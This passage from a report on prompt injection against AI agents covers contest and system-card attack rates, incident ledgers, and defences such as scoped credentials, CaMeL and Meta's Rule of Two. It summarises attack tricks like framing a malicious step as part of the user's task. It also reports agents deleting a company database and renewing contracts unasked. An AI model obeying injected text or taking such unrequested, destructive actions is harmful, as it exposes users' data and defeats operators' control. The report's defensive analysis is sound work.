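Requiring the action to be hidden lowers these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other conditions in about 53% of those cases, which gives its 8.5% success rate. The 16% is more relevant to an operator who mainly wants to know whether the agent will do harm. The rates also depend on whether they are counted per attempt or per submission, because participants could try an attack, see the response, and submit only the promising ones for judging.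 Successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

Attacks that worked on a strong model often worked on weaker ones. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the selected attacks that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

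An expert with the same information as the participants could succeed more often than the paper's average rates, which it describes as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to an attacker who gets one turn. Participants had unusual advantages, since they could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed. But the rates include everyone's failed drafts, even those of beginners, and a few skilled people accounted for a disproportionate share of the results. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off. In the only model tested both ways, Kimi K2, 35% of the rerun attacks succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it.

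### The developers' own figures

AI developers publish system cards that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. The most useful recent comparison comes from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which Schneier quoted in July 2026. The comparison uses an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection, apparently Gray Swan's, and gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

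| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the attack success rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. This is not comparable with the 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which allows 15 attempts. When both models face the same number of attempts, the gap in the table is about tenfold, which is still large.

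Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, though it didn't design the benchmark if the benchmark is Gray Swan's. Gray Swan also gave each participating laboratory the attacks made on its own models in the contest, to help it improve them. If the benchmark still contains similar attacks, a good score may partly reflect the laboratory's work on those attacks. The score would then show real progress against known methods but be weaker evidence of resistance to new ones.

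The table is also a few months old. In its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the model as its most robust to date on the same kind of benchmark. In November, Anthropic replaced that model with those announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

One model's attack success rate varies from test to test, so a headline could report any of several figures. Opus 4.8's rate on the benchmark was 0.5% for one attempt and 5.5% for 15. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that in Anthropic's own coding test, which made 200 adaptive attempts per scenario, the rate was 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for the newer Fable 5.

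Outside researchers disagree with Anthropic about how to describe its mixed results. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but that it fell between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the new model and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections, and the card gave this little emphasis under a reassuring headline. The analysts found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The criticism and the benchmark result can both be correct, because a model can improve against one set of attacks while getting worse against another. The most useful test for an operator is therefore the one that most resembles the planned use.

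OpenAI and Google have published less that an operator could use in this way. VentureBeat compared the companies' disclosures at the time of GPT-5.2 and found that only Anthropic showed how the attack success rate changed between 1 and 200 attempts. Promptfoo ran its own tests on GPT-5.2, in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time in multi-turn conversations. These results show how much a single-message test can miss, but jailbreaks come from the user, so they don't measure how often indirect injection succeeds.

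*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the vendor PromptArmor, tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newer models. The company benefits from finding what others miss, but if its claim is right, a score of zero on another benchmark may only mean that that benchmark's attacks were too weak.

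### What repetition does to a small rate

A rate of 0.5% sounds safe, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995^200). That chance passes 50% at the 139th attempt and is over 99% after 1,000.

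Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Real attempts often aren't independent, as the published figures show. For Opus 5, the formula predicts an attack success rate of 3.0% within 15 attempts, based on the single-attempt rate of 0.2%, but the measured rate is 2.0%. For Opus 4.8, it predicts 7.2%, but the measured rate is 5.5%. Rounding is too small to explain either gap.

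The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, five of 1,000 agents obey any injected instruction and the other 995 never do. An attacker who tries once on each agent succeeds 0.5% of the time. Trying 200 times on each still breaks only those five, so the share of broken agents stays at 0.5% instead of rising to the 63% the formula predicts. Whenever the chance of success varies between targets, applying the formula to the average rate overstates how many will eventually be broken.

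The 2026 competition shows the same effect. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Part of the shortfall is because participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others.

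An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts, because *p* rises from one attempt to the next. In the Clawith case, the attacker learned from Morty's refusals what kind of permission to invent, so the chance of success rose from low on the first message to good on the fifth.

A large number of attacks can also rely on very few methods. Help Net Security reports that one automated tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and a competing tool found 4,282. The researchers believe both tools tended to find a trick that worked and then reword it for task after task. A vendor that advertises thousands of tested attacks may therefore have tested an agent against only a handful of methods.

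Suppose an attacker sends one malicious email to 200 employees whose assistants all use the same model, and each email has a 0.5% chance of succeeding. The average number of successes is one, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one mailbox leaks. If the email works on either every assistant or none, there is a 0.5% chance that all 200 mailboxes leak at once. The actual risk lies between these two cases, and a company that uses one model everywhere should worry more about the rare case in which all its assistants fail together.

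### Attempts, successes and losses in real use

Outside tests, nobody controls the attacks or sees all the results. An attempt is planting or sending an instruction, a success is an agent following it, and a loss is the resulting harm to the victim. Reports of one don't always include the others. The "productivity-suite" campaign included 23 attempts with no known success. EchoLeak worked but had no known victims, and the Binance theft was a huge loss with no reported injection.

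Searches of the web can count attempted attacks at most, not successful ones. Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all found instructions for AI systems on public pages, but this doesn't show how many agents read those pages or what they did next. Counts from security products don't measure successes either, because a product can count only the attacks it detects, and the ones it blocks have failed.

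Unlike tests, incident records start with harm that somebody noticed. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, keeps a ledger of cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger held 59 publicly reported incidents by 30 October 2026, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time between an agent's first harmful action and public disclosure was 70 days. The true delay is probably longer, because the ledger leaves out incidents that companies hadn't yet disclosed or never will.

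Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, which readers need to tell injections from misconfigurations and honest mistakes. Only 12%, about seven of 59, named the exact model and version, and without that information readers can't check whether agents that do well in tests also cause fewer incidents.

Many recorded incidents have no attacker. mrdecentralize (2026), a newsletter on agent security, reports that the company Cyera reviewed 7,200 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 188 such incidents, in which an autonomous agent did the damage. The deletion of PocketOS's database was an incident of this kind. Such cases would inflate a total of "AI agent attacks", but omitting them would understate the harm that agents do.

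Companies report far more incidents than public ledgers record. Anhaia, in *Two-Thirds of AI-Agent Security Incidents Share One Pattern*, cites an April 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security in which 65% of organisations had had at least one cybersecurity incident caused by AI agents in the past year. In the same report, 61% reported data exposure and 35% reported financial losses. If the 35% is a share of the affected organisations, about 23% of all organisations in the report lost money. These figures are hard to reconcile with 59 public incidents worldwide over a slightly longer period unless most incidents stay private, the two sources define an incident very differently, or both. For example, a company might report that an agent briefly showed a file to the wrong colleague, but that incident would never appear in a public ledger.

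Calculating an overall success rate requires knowing how many hostile instructions agents read and how many they obeyed, and neither number is available. Victims may not notice a successful injection, especially if the agent hides it, and most agents keep no record of the hostile text they read and ignored.

The missing numbers can greatly change the estimated risk. An agent might read 100 messages from strangers every day and obey 0.5% of the hostile ones. If one message in 10,000 is hostile, the agent reads three or four hostile messages a year, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%. If one in 100 is hostile, it reads 365 a year, and the chance rises to about 84%, assuming independence, even though the model and its tested success rate are the same. A public support desk may be much closer to the second case than a private inbox is, and an attacker who targets either can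 change the share of hostile messages overnight.

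## What defences stop, and what they cost

An operator can limit the harm from strangers' hostile messages, but can't control how many arrive. Some defences close off the agent's interfaces and cut its permissions. Others make the model less likely to obey a stranger, or restrict what its tools can do if it does. Nearly all of them have a drawback for the user, usually lost time or a task that the agent can no longer do.

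### Logins, credentials and network limits

A login on a control panel or tool server keeps out strangers who would otherwise connect and give orders, but it doesn't protect against a hostile email that the agent fetches itself. It takes about as little effort as any defence, because the owner only has to keep a password or token safe. Microsoft reports that more than half of the exploitation it sees of programs running in the cloud, including AI applications, stems from misconfigurations. It advises companies to require authentication even on internal AI services, and to make any public access a deliberate decision.

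Narrower credentials limit the damage when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, describes how to issue them. When someone gives the agent a task, the system creates a token tied to that person, that agent and the permitted purpose. The agent's software exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action. The credential stays outside the context window, so the model can't reveal it, and the service that receives the request independently checks whether the action is allowed.

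Under this arrangement, Railway would have rejected the request that deleted PocketOS's database, because the agent's credential would have worked only for web domains. The tampered version of Cline was released eight days after the company thought it had replaced its tokens, so a publishing token that expired within an hour would also have been useless to whoever released it.

The service has to check permissions every time an agent uses it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six government agencies in five countries, warns that if an agent's permissions are checked only at start-up, an attacker who later takes over one of its components can keep using the old approval. OpenAI says that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate jobs. A stopped agent may have passed a valid token to another service, and revoking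 a credential doesn't halt work already under way.

Even a narrow credential permits some harmful actions. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a new contract. A rule that catches this has to describe the task as well as the payment, which makes the rule much harder to write. Temporary permissions are also awkward for recurring jobs. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from its owner's inbox and would need its access renewed each time.

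A sandbox doesn't check whether an email is legitimate. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox lets the agent send mail, an injected instruction can still make it send private data in a plausible message. Sandboxes can also have holes, as Pasquini and colleagues found, and owners can turn them off. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenClaw lets users disable both its sandbox and its check on plugin signatures.

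Operators can also restrict where the agent sends data. A list of approved destinations stops most direct uploads to an attacker's server, though EchoLeak got round such a list through an approved Microsoft service. The Frontier Model Forum describes a narrower rule, used by some developers, that lets the agent automatically open only web addresses that are already publicly indexed. If an injected instruction makes the model write a stolen password into a web address, that address is new and so not indexed, and the software won't open it. The rule also blocks some legitimate links, such as private links to shared documents, and it has no effect on email.

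### Checking the configuration before launch

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a free scanner that can find some of these mistakes before anyone else does. It reads an agent's Python code and settings without running the agent, and looks for credentials left in files, tool servers with access to too much of the disk, missing authentication, and tools that pass the model's output straight into a command. The scanner also has a separate command that connects to a running tool server and checks its tool descriptions for hidden instructions, without calling any of the tools.

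The researchers tested Agent Audit on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners raised no false alarms but found far fewer flaws. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit found 11, though Bandit's results account for only 37 of the flaws. The comparison favours Agent Audit, because its developers also built the test set and almost a quarter of the flaws were in MCP settings that the other scanners don't analyse. It still shows that a company can't rely on its existing code scanner to check an agent.

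One of the two flaws Agent Audit missed was a credential in a Markdown file, a plain-text format often used for coding agents' instructions. Radware found many leaked keys in such files, so this gap is more serious than it looks from a score of 40 out of 42. The scanner also can't determine what a credential allows. It might have flagged the token in PocketOS's files, but the files would not have shown that Railway accepted it for deletions. And the scanner doesn't test whether the model follows injected instructions.

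A scan takes about a second, so the main burden is the time people spend on false alarms. Operators also have to repeat the scan whenever the configuration or a tool changes.

### Training the model and filtering what it reads

Developers train models on examples of injected instructions and teach them to give the operator and user priority over text from elsewhere. They also add filters, often smaller models, that look for attacks in the incoming text or in the agent's planned actions. The harness can also mark outside text so that the model recognises it more easily. These defences are attractive because the agent keeps its tools and the user hardly notices them.

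In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* showed that published results for such defences could be misleading. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but had often tested them with fixed collections of known attacks. The new tests let the attacker adapt to each defence, using automated search, models trained to write attacks, and a contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

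Two of the defences emphasised the user's request. One marked the trusted text, and the other repeated the request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One successful approach presented the malicious task as a step needed to complete the user's task. Reminding the model of the user's task doesn't help against this, because the model treats the malicious step as part of that task.

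The 90% figure comes from tests of whether a determined attacker could break each defence, so it isn't the risk that an ordinary company faces. The researchers assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power and, in some tests, access to the model's internal workings. They also tested the defences one at a time, whereas a real product may combine several.

In later tests, models were harder to fool but not immune. Participants in the 2026 Gray Swan competition still found successful attacks on every model. Claude Opus 5 resisted attacks better than earlier Claude models, but some attacks still succeeded. Neither test repeats the 2025 experiments on the same defences, so we can't measure progress by comparing the results directly.

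Filters have a mixed record in real products. Microsoft's detector missed the EchoLeak email, Google's missed Miggo's calendar invitation, and Costello's attack succeeded with ServiceNow's protection on. These cases are little evidence of how many cruder attacks the filters stopped, but they show that an attacker can avoid suspicious wording. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because there are endless ways to rephrase an order. A stricter filter catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate text, such as a security newsletter that quotes an injection to explain it.

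Filters are more useful alongside monitoring. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so a sudden run of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. Spotting such a run requires detailed logs, which can contain private messages. OpenAI therefore advises companies to record who authorised an action, where it went and what changed, while keeping as little of the content as possible.

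### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps hostile text away from the model that decides what to do, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising that text. Suppose a manager asks her AI assistant to send the company's price list to the address a customer gives in his latest email.

1. A planning model reads the manager's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. The program finds the email, extracts the address, fetches the price list and sends it.
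2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program step by step.
3. To get the address, the interpreter gives the email to another model that has no tools. That model can return an address, but it can't call anything.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from. It knows that the price list came from the company's files and the address from an outsider's email.
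5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the data against the operator's rules. These might let the price list go to any customer but keep personnel files inside the company. If the rules don't allow the message, the interpreter stops it.

Suppose the email also contains a hidden order to forward the company's merger plans. The model that reads the email may be fooled, but it can't add a step to the program, and no existing step looks for merger plans. The model could still return the wrong address, and the price list might then go to a stranger unless a rule prevents it. Miggo's calendar attack should fail in the same way, because a plan for checking whether Saturday is free wouldn't need a step that creates an event.

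The Frontier Model Forum calls this a deterministic guarantee, meaning that the interpreter enforces its rules however persuasive the text is. The protection depends on those rules, so an operator who allows any document to go to any address found in an email loses most of it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some features of Python make it difficult to prove in advance where data will flow, even in CaMeL's restricted version. CaMeL also can't ensure that outside text is true, so the assistant may still include false information from a customer's email in a summary.

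Malicious tools are a harder problem. The planning model needs a description of each tool, so a poisoned description could still influence the plan. The interpreter's rules might stop any resulting leak, but the operator can no longer assume that the plan reflects only the manager's request.

CaMeL makes an agent less flexible. It suits requests whose steps are clear from the start. It is a poor fit for "deal with anything urgent in my inbox", where the right action depends on what the emails say, or for asking a coding agent to follow the installation steps in a README. Somebody also has to write and maintain rules for every tool. If the rules are too strict, the agent either fails at ordinary tasks or keeps asking for permission.

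A less demanding design puts a program between an ordinary agent and its tools. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software in which the model proposes each action, and the host application decides whether to allow it and records the decision. The model can still change its plan as it reads. But Jin and colleagues don't claim a formal guarantee of safety, and an injected instruction can still succeed if it asks for an action that the host allows.

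David C recommends that while a model is processing someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An unknown sender can't send mail from the manager's account, so her assistant shouldn't be able to either while it is reading that sender's message. Under this rule, Costello's help-desk ticket would have failed, because the agents reading it would have had only the access of the ordinary user who wrote it. However, the rule would also leave an assistant able to do very little with most incoming mail.

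### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a limit on each session. Without supervision, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that could otherwise leak its owner's inbox. The assistant can have access to private data and send messages freely if it reads mail only from trusted senders, but then it ignores new customers. It can read mail from anyone and send messages freely if it has no real private data, which suits a test environment but makes it little use as a personal assistant. Or it can read mail from anyone and have access to private data if it sends new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked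 the draft. For most owners the last option gives up the least, since the assistant can still read and summarise everything.

An agent's capabilities can sometimes change during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. The change must not be reversed, because hostile text from the web may still be in the context window. An agent that needs to browse the web, read private data and communicate externally all at once can still run under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

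The rule is easy to apply before launch and doesn't require an estimate of how often the model obeys injections. But it wouldn't have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. That agent was following its operator's instructions and had read no hostile text. It had B and C, which the rule permits. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and recommends using it in addition to least privilege.

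Two properties can also be enough for an attack. When someone posing as Ash's owner told it to send an accusation to its contacts, the message caused the harm, so the attacker didn't need private files. Meta's rule aims to prevent only the most serious consequences of injection, and Meta lists spam and false information among the problems that remain.

Limiting an agent to email from trusted senders doesn't keep out all hostile text, because a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email, or a thief may be using the colleague's account. Memory poisoning can also carry hostile text from one session to the next, so the software has to treat anything the agent saved while browsing as untrustworthy input.

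Meta also concedes that some popular uses don't fit its rule. A background process that reads incoming documents, consults internal records and updates other systems needs all three properties, and waiting for a person would defeat its purpose. Meta is researching whether other AI systems could supervise such agents. That would bring back the uncertainty the rule avoids, because an attacker might fool the supervisor too.

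### What a person can catch

Human approval can stop honest mistakes as well as attacks, and it leaves the agent able to do almost anything the owner wants. It works only if the right person sees the right information and reads it. The agent Ash asked the wrong person before it wiped its email set-up, so the software should send approval requests to the owner rather than let the model choose whom to ask.

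The approval screen also has to show what the action will do. In the WhatsApp demonstration, Cursor's screen left most of the message out of view. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the data or system involved, and the destination, rather than only the name of a familiar service. Following that advice, the screen would have shown an unfamiliar phone number and the full message. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should produce these details, because a model following an injected instruction might make the action sound harmless.

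Even a clear approval screen doesn't help if nobody reads it. Meta mentions users who confirm warnings blindly, and the Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether some approval steps create only an illusion of oversight. This gets worse when many agents work in parallel and produce more than one person can review.

The obvious remedy is to ask for approval only when an action matters. OpenAI suggests working out the most serious action an agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision. Under this approach, an agent needs approval to move money or change a live system, but not to read a public web page. The threshold has to cover earlier steps as well as the final one, because an assistant that has already read confidential records could send them out through another permitted route even if its emails need approval.

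An agent that has to wait for approval works more slowly and can't finish its work overnight. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push employees towards tools that their employer doesn't supervise. A slightly less strict process may therefore protect a company more than a perfect one that its employees avoid.

### A thousand hostile emails a month

Suppose a company's email assistant receives 1,000 hostile emails a month, and each has a 0.5% chance of making it send private data to an outsider. On average, five succeed each month (1,000 × 0.005). If a person reviews every message before it goes out and catches 90% of the leaks, an average of 0.5 a month still get through, or six a year. If the emails succeed independently, the chance of at least one leak in a given month is about 39%.

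Removing the assistant's ability to email outsiders blocks this route whatever the model does. The model will still try to follow five injected instructions a month, but it can't carry them out by email.

| Change to the assistant | Average leaks by email each month | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Nothing |
| A model with a 0.2% rate instead of 0.5% | 2 | Perhaps the choice of a cheaper model |
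| Approval that catches half the leaks | 2.5 | Time to check every outgoing message |
| Approval that catches 90% | 0.5 | The same, with more careful reading |
| No sending to outsiders | 0 | Automatic replies to customers and suppliers |
| No reading of mail from strangers | 0 from these emails | Help with mail from new contacts |

The 90% figure is optimistic for a busy office. If the assistant also drafts 2,000 legitimate messages a month, about one in 400 messages awaiting approval is a leak. A person who has approved hundreds of harmless drafts is unlikely to read the next one closely. An attacker who knows how the approval screen works can also write a message that looks normal on it.

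A filter that removes 90% of hostile emails would reduce the five leaks a month to 0.5, and approval that catches 90% of those would leave 0.05, or one leak every 20 months. This assumes the approver is just as good at catching attacks that got past the filter. But those attacks may be the ones that look most like ordinary business, so the approver may miss more of them.

The zeros in the table apply only to leaks by email. An assistant that can't write to outsiders could still put private data in a shared calendar event or in the web address of an image, as Gemini and Copilot did. It could also follow an instruction to delete messages or leave an urgent one out of a summary. The operator has to block each of these actions separately or accept the risk.

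One compromise is to let the assistant reply automatically to established contacts and save all other replies as drafts, so the user has far fewer messages to check. This prevents unknown senders from receiving private data, though a criminal who has taken over a contact's account could still receive it. For many companies this would be a good compromise.

### Will training be enough?

David C doubts that developers will ever eliminate prompt injection. Consistent with that view, OpenAI's guide advises security teams to assume that context is untrusted and to use controls that still work when the agent is mistaken or manipulated. It describes instructions to the agent as a weak defence on their own.

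Other organisations leave open the possibility that models will improve. Meta calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs", but presents its Rule of Two as a measure to use until models can reliably detect and refuse it. The US standards agency NIST wrote in August 2026 that safeguards built into the model are, on their own, "not yet fully equipped" for the security problems that agents create.

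Training has already made models somewhat more resistant to injection, which is the best argument for continuing it. Claude Opus 5, for example, resisted indirect injection better than Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark. Developers can keep training models against simulated attackers and add new attacks as people discover them. A more resistant model protects against harms that permissions can't prevent, such as a distorted summary, and users don't have to give up any features.

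But a lower rate may still be too high. At the 0.2% rate in the table, the assistant that receives 1,000 hostile emails a month would obey about 24 of them a year. The rate would have to fall to about 0.008% for it to obey only one a year. An assistant that receives 30 hostile emails a year would obey about one every 17 years at the 0.2% rate. The same model could therefore be good enough for a private inbox but far from good enough for a public support desk.

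The two sides disagree more about what might eventually be possible than about what to do now. For now, it makes sense to rely on the model where a mistake would be minor and reversible, and to use fixed limits where obeying a single instruction could empty a bank account or publish a customer database. Operators could relax those limits later if the evidence justified it.

### What official guidance recommends

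In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate led agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK in publishing joint guidance on agents. The guidance says organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and consider whether a simpler solution would do. Taken literally, this would rule out many of the uses companies are buying agents for, including an assistant with access to a manager's whole inbox. The same document says agents already support critical work in infrastructure and defence, so current practice differs noticeably from the advice.

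The agencies also want companies to manage agents within their existing security programmes rather than separately. Experts who responded to a US government request for information broadly agreed. They thought that basic security principles still apply but need adapting for agents (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, 2026).

NIST is working on that adaptation. In early 2026 it launched an initiative on agent standards, focused on how agents prove their identity, what permissions they receive and how systems record their actions, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In a February discussion paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST was still asking companies basic questions, such as how AI agents differ from other software agents and how an organisation might identify them.

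The paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE, set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, separate from that of the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. The system should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and record its actions in a log that the agent can't alter.

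These principles would address several real failures, such as the broad token at PocketOS and the ServiceNow agents' use of an administrator's authority. But they aren't yet a product specification. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, and plans to publish a practical guide with working examples. On 9 November it also released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as a September executive order requires of US federal agencies.

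Another document, published on 16 October by NIST and two US security agencies, covers incidents during the training and testing of agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists some of the document's ten voluntary practices, including least privilege, strict lists of permitted network destinations and a way to shut an agent down quickly. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations. Companies that use agents can also apply the practices, but the document's definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that nobody instructed, and the agencies count an attacker's injected order as an instruction. A company that adopts this definition would need a separate category for injection, or its records would miss many of the attacks on its agents.

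### Who is responsible for what

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* addresses developers, vendors and operators. The Frontier Model Forum divides the work in more detail. It says model developers should improve resistance to injection and memory poisoning. Companies that deploy agents should provide sandboxes, restrict access and monitor behaviour. Users decide how much access to grant, and the Forum says they need enough information to understand the risks.

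OpenAI divides security work according to who runs the agent. A company that runs the agent on its own systems is responsible for the execution environment, credentials and access controls, while the vendor mainly supplies the model. If the vendor runs the agent, it takes on more of the security work, including keeping customers' data separate and protecting any credentials it stores. The customer still decides who may use the agent, what it can reach and which actions need approval. OpenAI says that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome in either case.

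As a vendor, OpenAI benefits from a rule that leaves the final responsibility with its customers. The rule is reasonable for choices customers can see and control, such as giving an agent access to a folder, but less so for a flaw like AgentForger, which only OpenAI could fix, or a default customers don't know about, such as ServiceNow's automatic agent teams. Vendors can prevent much of this by shipping restrictive defaults and stating plainly what each permission allows, as Mage AI did in part when it turned authentication on for everyone.
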